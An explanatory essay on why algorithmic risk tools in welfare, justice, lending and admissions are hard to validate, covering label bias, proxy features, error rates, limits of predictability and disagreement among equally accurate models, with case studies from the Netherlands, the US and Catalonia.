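# Why algorithmic decisions are hard to foresee and reverse-engineer, and why no single fairness measure avoids perverse effects

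## Learned decision rules and how their errors are counted

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use computer predictions to help decide whom to lend to, hire, release before trial or investigate. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, add child protection, immigration detention and public health. Sometimes officials write the decision rule themselves. The Dutch agency that pays student grants, for instance, gave each student points for type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, and used the total to decide whom to check for fraud. Other systems use a learned rule, usually called a model, where a computer program works out how much each fact about a person should count by fitting the rule to records of past cases.

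Before an organisation uses a learned rule, it needs to know how the rule will treat people who are not in the records, and owning the model is not enough to know this. Rotterdam had all the code and data behind the model it used to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations, yet it changed its choice of input data four times before withdrawing the model in 2021. People outside the organisation, such as rejected applicants, journalists and regulators, usually see only some of the decisions and have to infer the rule from them. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years on requests to governments across Europe, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave it the model itself.

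People who build or regulate such tools also want them to treat groups fairly, and researchers have proposed several numerical measures of fairness. Can a tool satisfy all of these measures at once, and does enforcing one help the people it is supposed to protect?

### From past cases to a score

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them every year. From 2017 it chose some of those cases with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. They built the model from a table of people the city had already investigated, with one row per person. The columns held 315 *features*, the recorded facts from which the model makes its prediction. These included age, gender, neighbourhood, languages spoken and caseworkers' impressions, including comments on physical appearance. Another column held the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict,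 which was either "yes fraud" or "no fraud".

*Training* is the search for a rule that reproduces the labels from the features as closely as possible. Rotterdam's program did this with decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person (is this person a woman?), and each path through the questions ends in a number. The program built 500 trees, fitting each new tree to the mistakes of the earlier ones. It added up a person's 500 numbers and scaled the sum to a *score* between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of fraud. A reader could follow any single tree by hand, but the score depends on all 500.

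A score becomes a decision only when someone picks a *threshold*, the cut-off above which the tool flags a person. Rotterdam ranked everyone and took its cases from the top tenth of the list, about 1,000 people in an average year. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, shows that if the score is a correct probability, a threshold of one half minimizes total harm when a wrong flag and a missed case are equally harmful, and the threshold should be higher when a wrong flag does more harm. In the spam filter example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, someone who minds losing a real email more than seeing a junk one should not send everything with a 50% spam score to the spam folder.

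Builders normally set some labelled cases aside before training and test the finished model on them. These *held-out* cases let them check whether the model has learned a real pattern or just memorised the quirks of its examples. A common summary of the result is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that its model was only 50% better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing."

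A good result on held-out cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because those cases come from the same records as the training cases. They share every defect in how the organisation chose and labelled people, and they contain no information about what will change once the tool is in use.

### When the label misses what matters

Rotterdam wanted to find welfare fraud, but it trained its model on the verdicts of past investigations, which labelled honest mistakes as fraud along with deliberate cheating. The people investigated were not a representative sample of recipients. Some investigations followed anonymous tips, and some covered a whole category, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data carried the fraud label, while checks on a random sample found some irregularity in about 21%. The data contained 52 people under 27, whereas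 a representative dataset of the same size would have contained about 880. Age nonetheless influenced the score more than any other feature, and younger people scored higher.

The damage done by a label like this usually can't be measured, because nobody learns the truth about people who were never investigated. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating a food delivery company in which it is known exactly which couriers steal orders. In the first half of the simulated year, the company's automatic risk engine warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. Of the 456 warned couriers the company kept, 254 were also thieves.

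The researchers then asked AI models to find thieves among 308 couriers who had received a warning later in the year and were still working. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, trained fraud detectors with the engine's past deactivations as its main label. The detectors reached an AUC of 0.932 on later cases, measured against the same kind of label. Astra then missed all 78 couriers it should have caught and deactivated one who was not among them. Its instructions had recommended the engine's history as a guide. Given shorter instructions without that advice, Astra compared delivery evidence with the destination buildings and caught 40 of the 78 without banning an innocent courier.

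In criminal justice, the usual label is arrest. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but the records contain only the crimes for which the police arrested someone. Two people with the same chance of reoffending can therefore have different chances of re-arrest, as Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues point out in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). Narrowing the label to violent crime also leaves few examples to train on, because such re-arrests are rare (*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, 2026).

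More data can make this worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. If the police there catch a larger share of offences, the same record reflects fewer offences. That person may then be more likely than the other to be arrested again, but less likely to commit another crime. In that case, adding the district to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

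Their general result applies when, among people who are alike on every other feature, the extra feature rises with the recorded outcome and falls with the true one. If the score is linear in that feature, leaving it out lowers the average squared error on the true outcome, because the feature makes scores vary more and pushes them the wrong way. Arrest data can't show whether policing and crime fit this description, so it has to be assumed. They tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, but had to simulate the offences. The model without the district did better when they assumed that, at equal age and record, people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less, and worse when they assumed a strong enough link in the other direction.

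The evidence from healthcare is stronger because the researchers had data on both cost and illness. Hospitals use predicted medical spending as a proxy for medical need when choosing patients for extra care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending, then compared how many patients each would enrol who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The model with 128 features, which excluded past spending and demographics, found more of these patients at every programme size than the model with all 150 features.

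A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A child-protection hotline worker needs to know how likely a child is to be harmed if the agency does nothing. But the records include families the agency investigated and helped, and where the help worked, no new report followed. A model trained on all the records rates children like these as low-risk, so the agency may screen out families its help would benefit. One remedy is to train only on cases where the agency did not intervene. This works if the recorded features capture whatever influenced both the agency's choice and the outcome, and if the agency left some cases of every kind alone.

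AI systems also make this mistake when they write the models. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, asked 11 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for such predictors. With no hint in the request, the five newest targeted the right quantity in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of healthcare answers. The six older ones never did in either field. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't solve it. When the request plainly described how the agency's decisions affect outcomes, the newer models targeted the right quantity in at least 99% of answers, which suggests that they fail mostly because people leave out this information.

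### Features that stand in for group membership

Deleting the ethnicity or sex column from a model's data rarely stops the model from using that information, because other columns can reveal it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose records contain postcodes but not skin colour. Where people of different backgrounds live in different places, a rule based on postcode sorts applicants partly by background. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a first name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself.

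A single feature often reveals little about group membership. *Fairness and Machine Learning* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which was slightly more common among American women than men when the book was written. That difference is too small to be useful for guessing one visitor's gender, but a full browsing history holds many such weak clues, and together they can identify gender with high accuracy. If group membership helps to predict the label, a model trained without that column will tend to recover it from the others.

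In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) defines proxy capacity as how well someone could infer group membership from a feature. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, measures it at the feature's most revealing value, because an average can hide a value that reveals the group membership of a small number of people. A feature with high proxy capacity may still be useful. The length of an applicant's credit history helps predict default but also reveals a good deal about the applicant's age, so a lender that drops it loses information it has a legitimate reason to want.

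The Dutch student-grant checks show how strong the effect can be with only three features. The rule was written by hand, not learned from data, and used no information about students' origin. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, sorted the students of 2014 into three clusters by education, age and distance from their parents. In the cluster where the rule rated the largest share of students high-risk, 50% received that rating, and an estimated 41% of all students in the cluster had a non-European migration background. In the cluster with the smallest share, the figures were 3% and 10%. The researchers estimated the background figures from group statistics because they had no individual records of origin. The rule was used from 2012 to 2023, and the government later apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation.

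Rotterdam's model had about 20 features on language. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, set everyone's Dutch to poor in one and good in the other, and ran both through the model. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when their Dutch was set to poor. The city has since concluded that the language features were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It writes in the entry *reexamining benefit recipients* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that it cannot currently develop an improved model that fits its policy.

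### The table of errors

A tool that either flags a person or does not can produce two kinds of correct result and two kinds of error. A *true positive* is a flagged person who has the outcome, and a *false positive* is a flagged person who does not. A *false negative* is an unflagged person who has the outcome, and a *true negative* is an unflagged person who does not.

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people each, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B have the outcome. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people with the outcome and 20% of those without it.

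| | With the outcome | Without the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Group A, not flagged | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 500 |
| Group B, flagged | 160 true positives | 160 false positives | 320 |
| Group B, not flagged | 40 false negatives | 640 true negatives | 680 |

All the usual rates come from these eight counts. They differ in which people go into the denominator.

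| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of everyone, the share with the outcome | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Of everyone, the share flagged | 500/1,000 = 50% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
| True positive rate (recall) | Of those with the outcome, the share flagged | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | Of those with the outcome, the share missed | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
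| False positive rate | Of those without the outcome, the share flagged | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
| True negative rate | Of those without the outcome, the share left alone | 400/500 = 80% | 640/800 = 80% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Of those flagged, the share with the outcome | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |
| Negative predictive value | Of those not flagged, the share without the outcome | 400/500 = 80% | 640/680 = 94% |
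| Accuracy | Of everyone, the share classified correctly | 800/1,000 = 80% | 800/1,000 = 80% |

Readers most often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In group B the tool flags only 20% of the people without the outcome, yet half of its flags are wrong. This is because the group has 800 people without the outcome and 200 with it, so the tool flags 160 people wrongly (20% of 800) and 160 correctly (80% of 200). The chance that a flag is correct therefore differs between the two groups, although the tool is equally good at telling people apart in both. The fairness measures differ in which of these rates they require to match between groups.

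Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors a tool makes. A tool that flagged nobody in group B would be right about 800 out of 1,000, as accurate as this one, but would miss all 200 people it should have flagged.

Every rate in the table except the selection rate requires knowing who has the outcome. Precision requires checking only the people the tool flagged, while the other rates depend on the outcomes of people it did not flag. Lighthouse Reports never received Rotterdam's labels, so it could compare how often the model flagged men and women but not how often it was wrong about them. Where labels do exist, errors in them also distort the rates. Among the 659 simulated couriers, the base rate of theft is 31% if deactivation counts as proof of theft and 69% if one counts the actual thieves.

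## How far people's futures can be predicted

A model can be wrong about people even when its labels are accurate. Some of its errors come from too few training cases, missing features or a poor method, and an organisation can reduce these. Others come from chance events that nobody could have known about at the time. The balance between the two determines whether spending more on data and models will help.

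### What a better model can remove

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the police will arrest 30 of them again within a year. A model has to give all 100 the same score because nothing in its data tells them apart. Each outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 for no re-arrest, and the error is the squared difference between score and outcome. The best score for this group is its average outcome, 0.3, which gives an average error of 0.21. A model that gives them 0.5 instead has an average error of 0.25.

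The 0.21 is *irreducible error*, which remains even when a model gives every set of identical-looking people their true average. The extra 0.04 is *learning error*, which more cases or a better method can remove. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use the general form:

average of (Y − f(X))² = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E[Y | X])²

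Y is the outcome, X the features and f(X) the prediction. Var(Y | X) is how much outcomes vary among people with the same features, and E[Y | X] is their true average outcome.

The name "irreducible" is a little misleading, because it only means irreducible with these features. If the court also knew which of the 100 defendants had just lost a job, it could split them into two groups and might predict each group better. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes the same point about weather. A forecast for tomorrow based only on past years improves when today's temperature is added, but random winds overnight will still cause some error.

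Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reserve the term *aleatoric* error for randomness that no information could remove. They argue that nobody can know how much aleatoric error there is, because nobody can tell whether researchers have already collected all the useful information. Repeated poor predictions therefore don't prove that an outcome is unpredictable.

Collecting data on more people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Collecting more features about each person can reduce irreducible error, but it makes learning harder because fewer people share each combination of features.

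### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 a group led from Princeton University invited researchers to predict life outcomes for American teenagers and their families (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The data came from a study that had followed families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received outcomes from when the child was 15 for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half.

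The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit, material hardship, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's participation in job training. The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best R² among 160 teams was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four.

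A simple benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the best models, and better than many of the others. It used the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and tended to be wrong about the same families.

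To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. One boy, Charles (names are pseudonyms), was predicted to average 3.15 on a four-point scale but reported 1.75. He went to school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. A girl, Bella, lost her father after the last childhood survey. Data from before age nine could not have included either event.

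In other cases the information existed at the time but wasn't recorded in the survey. Lola did better than predicted, with help from an elderly neighbour and several relatives who weren't covered by the survey questions. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest option available, and it didn't show that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

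The interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for most children. Asking many more questions would have created a different problem, because even a model with 1,000 features has 500,500 quantities to estimate if it lets every pair of them interact, and it had only 2,121 families to learn from. The interviews are weaker evidence about causes, because people can usually find a reason for a bad school year afterwards, and the same event may have made no difference to another child.

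Predictions were also weak for most outcomes when researchers tested far more than six from the same study. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single feature was 0.01. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income, with an R² of 0.53. These are interim results from half of the families.

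Newer methods may do better on some tasks. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. The model correctly predicted the type of the next event in a person's life 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for decision trees. It got both the type and the age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%, so most of its advantage was in timing. But this task is easier than an agency's, which is to predict whether one particular event will happen by a certain date. In the study's task, there is always a next event, and some events follow almost automatically, as leaving military service follows joining it.

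### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The Fragile Families data covered only a few thousand families, so data on more people might have produced better predictions. A Dutch competition tested this with records on almost the whole population. Entrants used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results. Births are a good test because the records are accurate and there is little room to dispute whether someone had a child.

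The organisers scored the models by *F1*, which combines precision and the true positive rate as 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both rates are high, so a model can't score well by flagging everybody or by flagging only a few certain cases. It ignores true negatives and depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, the tool has the same error rates in both groups, but its F1 is 0.80 in group A and 0.62 in group B, where fewer people have the outcome.

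In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a survey that covered health, values, relationships, plans for children and many other topics. Outcomes were known for 1,382 people. In the second phase, 12 teams used government registers on about 6 million people, about 4 million of whom were for training. The registers covered income, jobs, education, housing and partners, and also linked people to their relatives, neighbours and colleagues.

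| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| People who had a child, share found | 66% | 64% |
| People predicted to have a child, share who did | 91% | 55% |
| People who had no child, share correctly predicted | 98% | 91% |

Both winners were sets of decision trees, the same general type of model as Rotterdam's. One team trained a transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, on sequences of life events. Another turned the registers into written life stories and trained a language model on them. These two models each scored 0.57, slightly below the trees' 0.59. A stronger language model might do better, since the secure computer limited what the teams could run and the one used, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

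The two winning scores are not directly comparable, because 22% of the survey sample had a child but only 15% of the register population did. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to the lower rate, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63. When they tested both models on the same people, the survey model had a smaller average squared error than the register model. So the data from about a thousand survey respondents were at least as useful as 4 million register entries.

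The main reason seems to be that the survey asked people whether and when they wanted a child. A model using only those answers reached 0.64, and most of the teams' survey models did no better. Without those answers, the winning survey model dropped from 0.76 to 0.65.

Training on more people would probably not have improved the predictions much. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases, and the survey model very little beyond about 1,000. Combining the teams' models didn't improve predictions either, although similarly accurate models sometimes disagreed about the same person. All five of the best register models missed 21% of the people who had a child. Later births were harder to predict than early ones, which makes sense because many of the children born in 2021 had already been conceived when the data ended.

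### Estimating the ceiling

How much of the remaining error is chance? For most life events there is no way to estimate this, but doctors and demographers know a good deal about the odds of conceiving and of carrying a pregnancy to term. Sivak and colleagues used this knowledge to simulate a population in which they controlled everything that mattered:

1. They took the age, partnership status and plans for children of 1,231 women in the survey, and drew from these repeatedly to create an artificial population.
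2. They assumed that everyone with a partner and a wish for a child within three years started trying at once and kept trying.
3. They gave each person a random monthly chance of conceiving and a random age at which she became sterile, both from published distributions. The simulation then drew lots, month by month, to decide who conceived, and again to decide which pregnancies ended in a live birth.
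4. They added births from failed contraception and assigned them at random to people who had a partner but didn't want a child. These made up between 1% and 17% of all births. The upper figure is the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.
5. They trained a simple model on part of this population, using age, partnership and plans, and tested it on the rest.

The model in the last step has every fact that influences the simulated births, so its errors are due to chance. Its F1 therefore estimates the best score anyone could reach. This was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers. The lower figure in each range is for the larger share of contraceptive failures.

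The best register model was 0.41 short of a perfect score, and the simulated chance events account for only 0.04 to 0.12 of that. To reach the lowest survey ceiling, the best survey model would have to find 83% of the people who had a child, instead of the 66% it found, without losing precision. Some of the shortfall comes from missing information. The registers contained nothing on people's plans, and neither dataset had genetic data or full medical records.

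The rest may be chance that the simulation left out. The simulated people never change their minds, always agree with their partners and never separate. Real people lose jobs, fall ill and meet someone new, and including the effects of these events on whether they have children would lower the ceiling. But some of the differences in fertility that count as luck in the simulation may have causes that a medical test could detect, which would raise the ceiling. So the study shows that luck in conception alone rules out perfect prediction, but not how much of the remaining gap better data would close.

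### From births to crime, fraud and default

The limit on how accurately births can be predicted comes from human biology and can't be applied to other outcomes. But in predicting births, millions of records couldn't replace one relevant question, which is a reason to doubt that a bigger dataset will fix a weak model of other outcomes.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that reviews of recidivism risk scores found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for tools used before trial, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of tools used at sentencing. For comparison, a basic model of Dutch births, using little more than age, education, partner and existing children, had an AUC of 0.79 on the register data. At a threshold of one half, that model identified only 12% of the people who had a child. The populations differ too much for a strict ranking, but recidivism scores show no sign of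 being unusually accurate, and arrest is a less reliable label than birth.

Detecting fraud differs from predicting someone's future because an investigator often wants to know about something that has already happened. In those cases, later chance events don't matter, and the right evidence could in principle show whether fraud occurred. Among the simulated couriers, delivery records revealed thieves whom the trained detectors had missed. Rotterdam's poor results may therefore be due more to its data and labels than to chance.

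Default on a loan lies in the future and can follow from a layoff or an illness, so chance matters more. The Fragile Families teams predicted layoffs and evictions very badly, but they were predicting years ahead without bank records. A lender can see recent payments and often needs to predict only a short way ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when an earlier measure of the outcome is informative or when the time span is very short.

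Tools in use also face a difficulty that was absent from these competitions. Cantrell and colleagues point out that their training and test cases came from the same years, whereas an agency applies its model to later years, when old patterns may no longer hold. People may also react to the predictions.

### Whether people predict any better

A model with modest accuracy may still be worth using if the alternative is a person who does worse. Psychologists have made this argument since Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarises two large reviews. In the first, mechanical rules were clearly better than human judgement in 46% of 136 comparisons, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. In the second, statistical methods did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and experts did better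 in 10%.

Recht argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee this result. The expert and the statistical rule both predict one of a few possible outcomes from the same recorded facts, and their scores are averaged over many cases. The best strategy is then to look up what usually happened to people with those facts, which is what a statistical rule does. An expert can do better by noticing something outside the record. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Such cases change the average only if they are common and experts recognise them reliably.

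Bail decisions provide recent evidence for both sides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained decision trees to predict which defendants would miss court or reoffend. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and they did this using the courts' random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

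A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 bail hearings. In a random half, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and eight facts about criminal history. With the score, the judge agreed with its recommendations slightly more often, but made about as many mistakes as without it. Following the recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than the judge alone at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge.

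The two studies tested different tools, and a simple score may fail where a model trained on local data would succeed. The quality of the judge matters too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a 2025 study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges improved on the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend.

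## Equally accurate models that decide differently

An organisation that trains a model could usually have ended up with many others about as accurate, for example by using a different random starting point or one more year of data. These models can give the same person different predictions, as some did in the Dutch birth competition. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Whether a bank approves an applicant can therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models it happened to use.

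### Measuring disagreement

Suppose two models are each wrong about 10 of 100 people. If they are wrong about the same 10, they give everyone the same prediction. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree about 20 people, because one model is right and the other wrong about each of them. Both models are 90% accurate in either case, so their accuracy doesn't show how many people they disagree about.

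The models that are nearly as accurate as the best one form the *Rashomon set*. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, use the standard definition:

Rashomon set = all models h in H with L(h) ≤ L(best) + ε

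H is the type of model being considered, L(h) is the share of people that model h gets wrong, and ε is a tolerance. If the best model gets 10% of people wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that type that gets at most 11% wrong.

*Self-consistency* is the chance that two different models picked at random from such a set give a particular person the same prediction. If r of K models are wrong about the person, r(K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs disagree. For example, if 3 of 10 models are wrong, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so self-consistency is 53%.

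Singh and Castillo also worked out how low the average over all people can fall. For a given error rate, disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people, which gives:

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. For two models with 10% error each, μ and δ are both 0.2 and the minimum is 80%, which matches the 20 disagreements in 100.

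A simpler measure is *ambiguity*, the share of people about whom at least two models in the set disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) measured it in groups of 100 neural networks. Changing the networks' random starting values often produced fewer near-best models than changing the order of the training data, but more disagreement among them. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide to how many people are affected. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes measures that companies could use to find and report people whose predictions conflict, as part of the accuracy requirements in the EU's AI law.

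### What the test leaves open

Near-best models can also differ in how they handle unfamiliar cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases. The builder gets one of these models more or less by accident, and can't tell from the held-out test how it will handle unfamiliar cases.

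Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the computer's random choices. Accuracy on ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Some models did much worse than others on the pixelated photos, and their accuracy on ordinary photos gave almost no indication of which ones would.

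Medical models behaved the same way. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease had similar AUCs on the usual test images but varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues also tested models that predict kidney injury from hospital records by changing the recorded time of day and removing some blood tests. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions in response, mostly in different cases.

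In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of medical image type and network design. The 50 models in each set differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of ordinary test images on which they did not all give the same diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

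The 50% figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted models as equally good if the confidence intervals around their error rates overlapped. The test included only 156 breast ultrasounds, so even models with error rates of 10% and 21% counted as equally good. A stricter test, which compares two models image by image, showed real differences between many of the models. But even under that test, some models were always statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

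One remedy is to run several models, accept their answer only when they all agree, and send the other cases to a doctor. This made the accepted answers more accurate, but on chest X-rays the models sometimes all made the same mistake. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested a similar check on language models in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. Using several models left far fewer wrong predictions unreviewed than using one, and sent only moderately more cases to experts. They also warn that models can agree and still be wrong.

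### A prison risk score in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner, such as drug abuse and level of education, to estimate the chance that they will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Staff use the result in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole.

Singh and Castillo built new models from 17,542 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. Someone can return to prison without reoffending, because a court may imprison them for a crime that predates their earlier sentence. Singh and Castillo therefore worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of reoffending into a program that labels each release.

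Their models add up whole-number points for each fact. Points are never negative, so a prisoner's progress can't raise the score. They searched for alternative models in two steps, which they repeated from ten random starting points:

1. They looked for the most accurate model of this kind on the training data.
2. Among models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, they looked for the smallest gaps in false positive and false negative rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They kept every model they found whose largest gap was within 5% of the smallest achieved.

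The search produced 78 models, which gave very different numbers of points to the same facts. For people released in 2019, two models picked at random still agreed 91% of the time on average, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The most accurate models were wrong about roughly 35% of this group. By the formula above, 78 models with that error rate could agree as little as 54% of the time. The actual models agreed much more because they were mostly wrong about the same people, perhaps partly due to irreducible error. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold.

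These results may not apply elsewhere, since earlier studies often found substantial disagreement between models, including on data from COMPAS, an American risk tool. The requirements on points and error gaps may also have excluded models that would have disagreed more. The search didn't find every near-best model, so even someone on whom all 78 models agree might get a different answer from one it missed.

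When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score that any of the 78 gives. The tool would then flag someone only if every model did. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Prisoners usually can't see how a tool scores them, so they have no way to show that an equally good model would have rated them lower.

| 1,881 people released in 2019 | RisCanvi | Most accurate new models (average of 10) | Lowest score from 78 models |
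|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

Only 29% of these people reoffended, so a tool that flagged nobody would be 71% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, is more informative here because that tool would score only 50%. The lowest-risk policy is barely better than a single new model on this measure. It would mainly trade one kind of error for another, wrongly flagging about 200 fewer people but missing about 77 more who reoffended.

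Some of the policy's success may also come from which people the training data include. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the data include only people who reoffended, because the five-year period for the others had not ended when the test year began. About 55% of the training cases are therefore reoffenders, and a policy that flags fewer people suits the 2019 group better. Raising a single model's threshold would also flag fewer people, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on having 78 models.

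### Whether a different score changes the decision

If a person makes the final decision, the choice of model may matter less. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained one model on a single year of the university's past admissions decisions and another on two years. The models had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on one set of held-out applicants, and 0.81 and 0.82 on another.

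Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 that showed which tenth of the ranking an applicant was in. The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show. This let them measure the effect of a higher score without deliberately scoring anyone with a worse model.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. The experiment rules out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point effect would still raise their chances by about a quarter.

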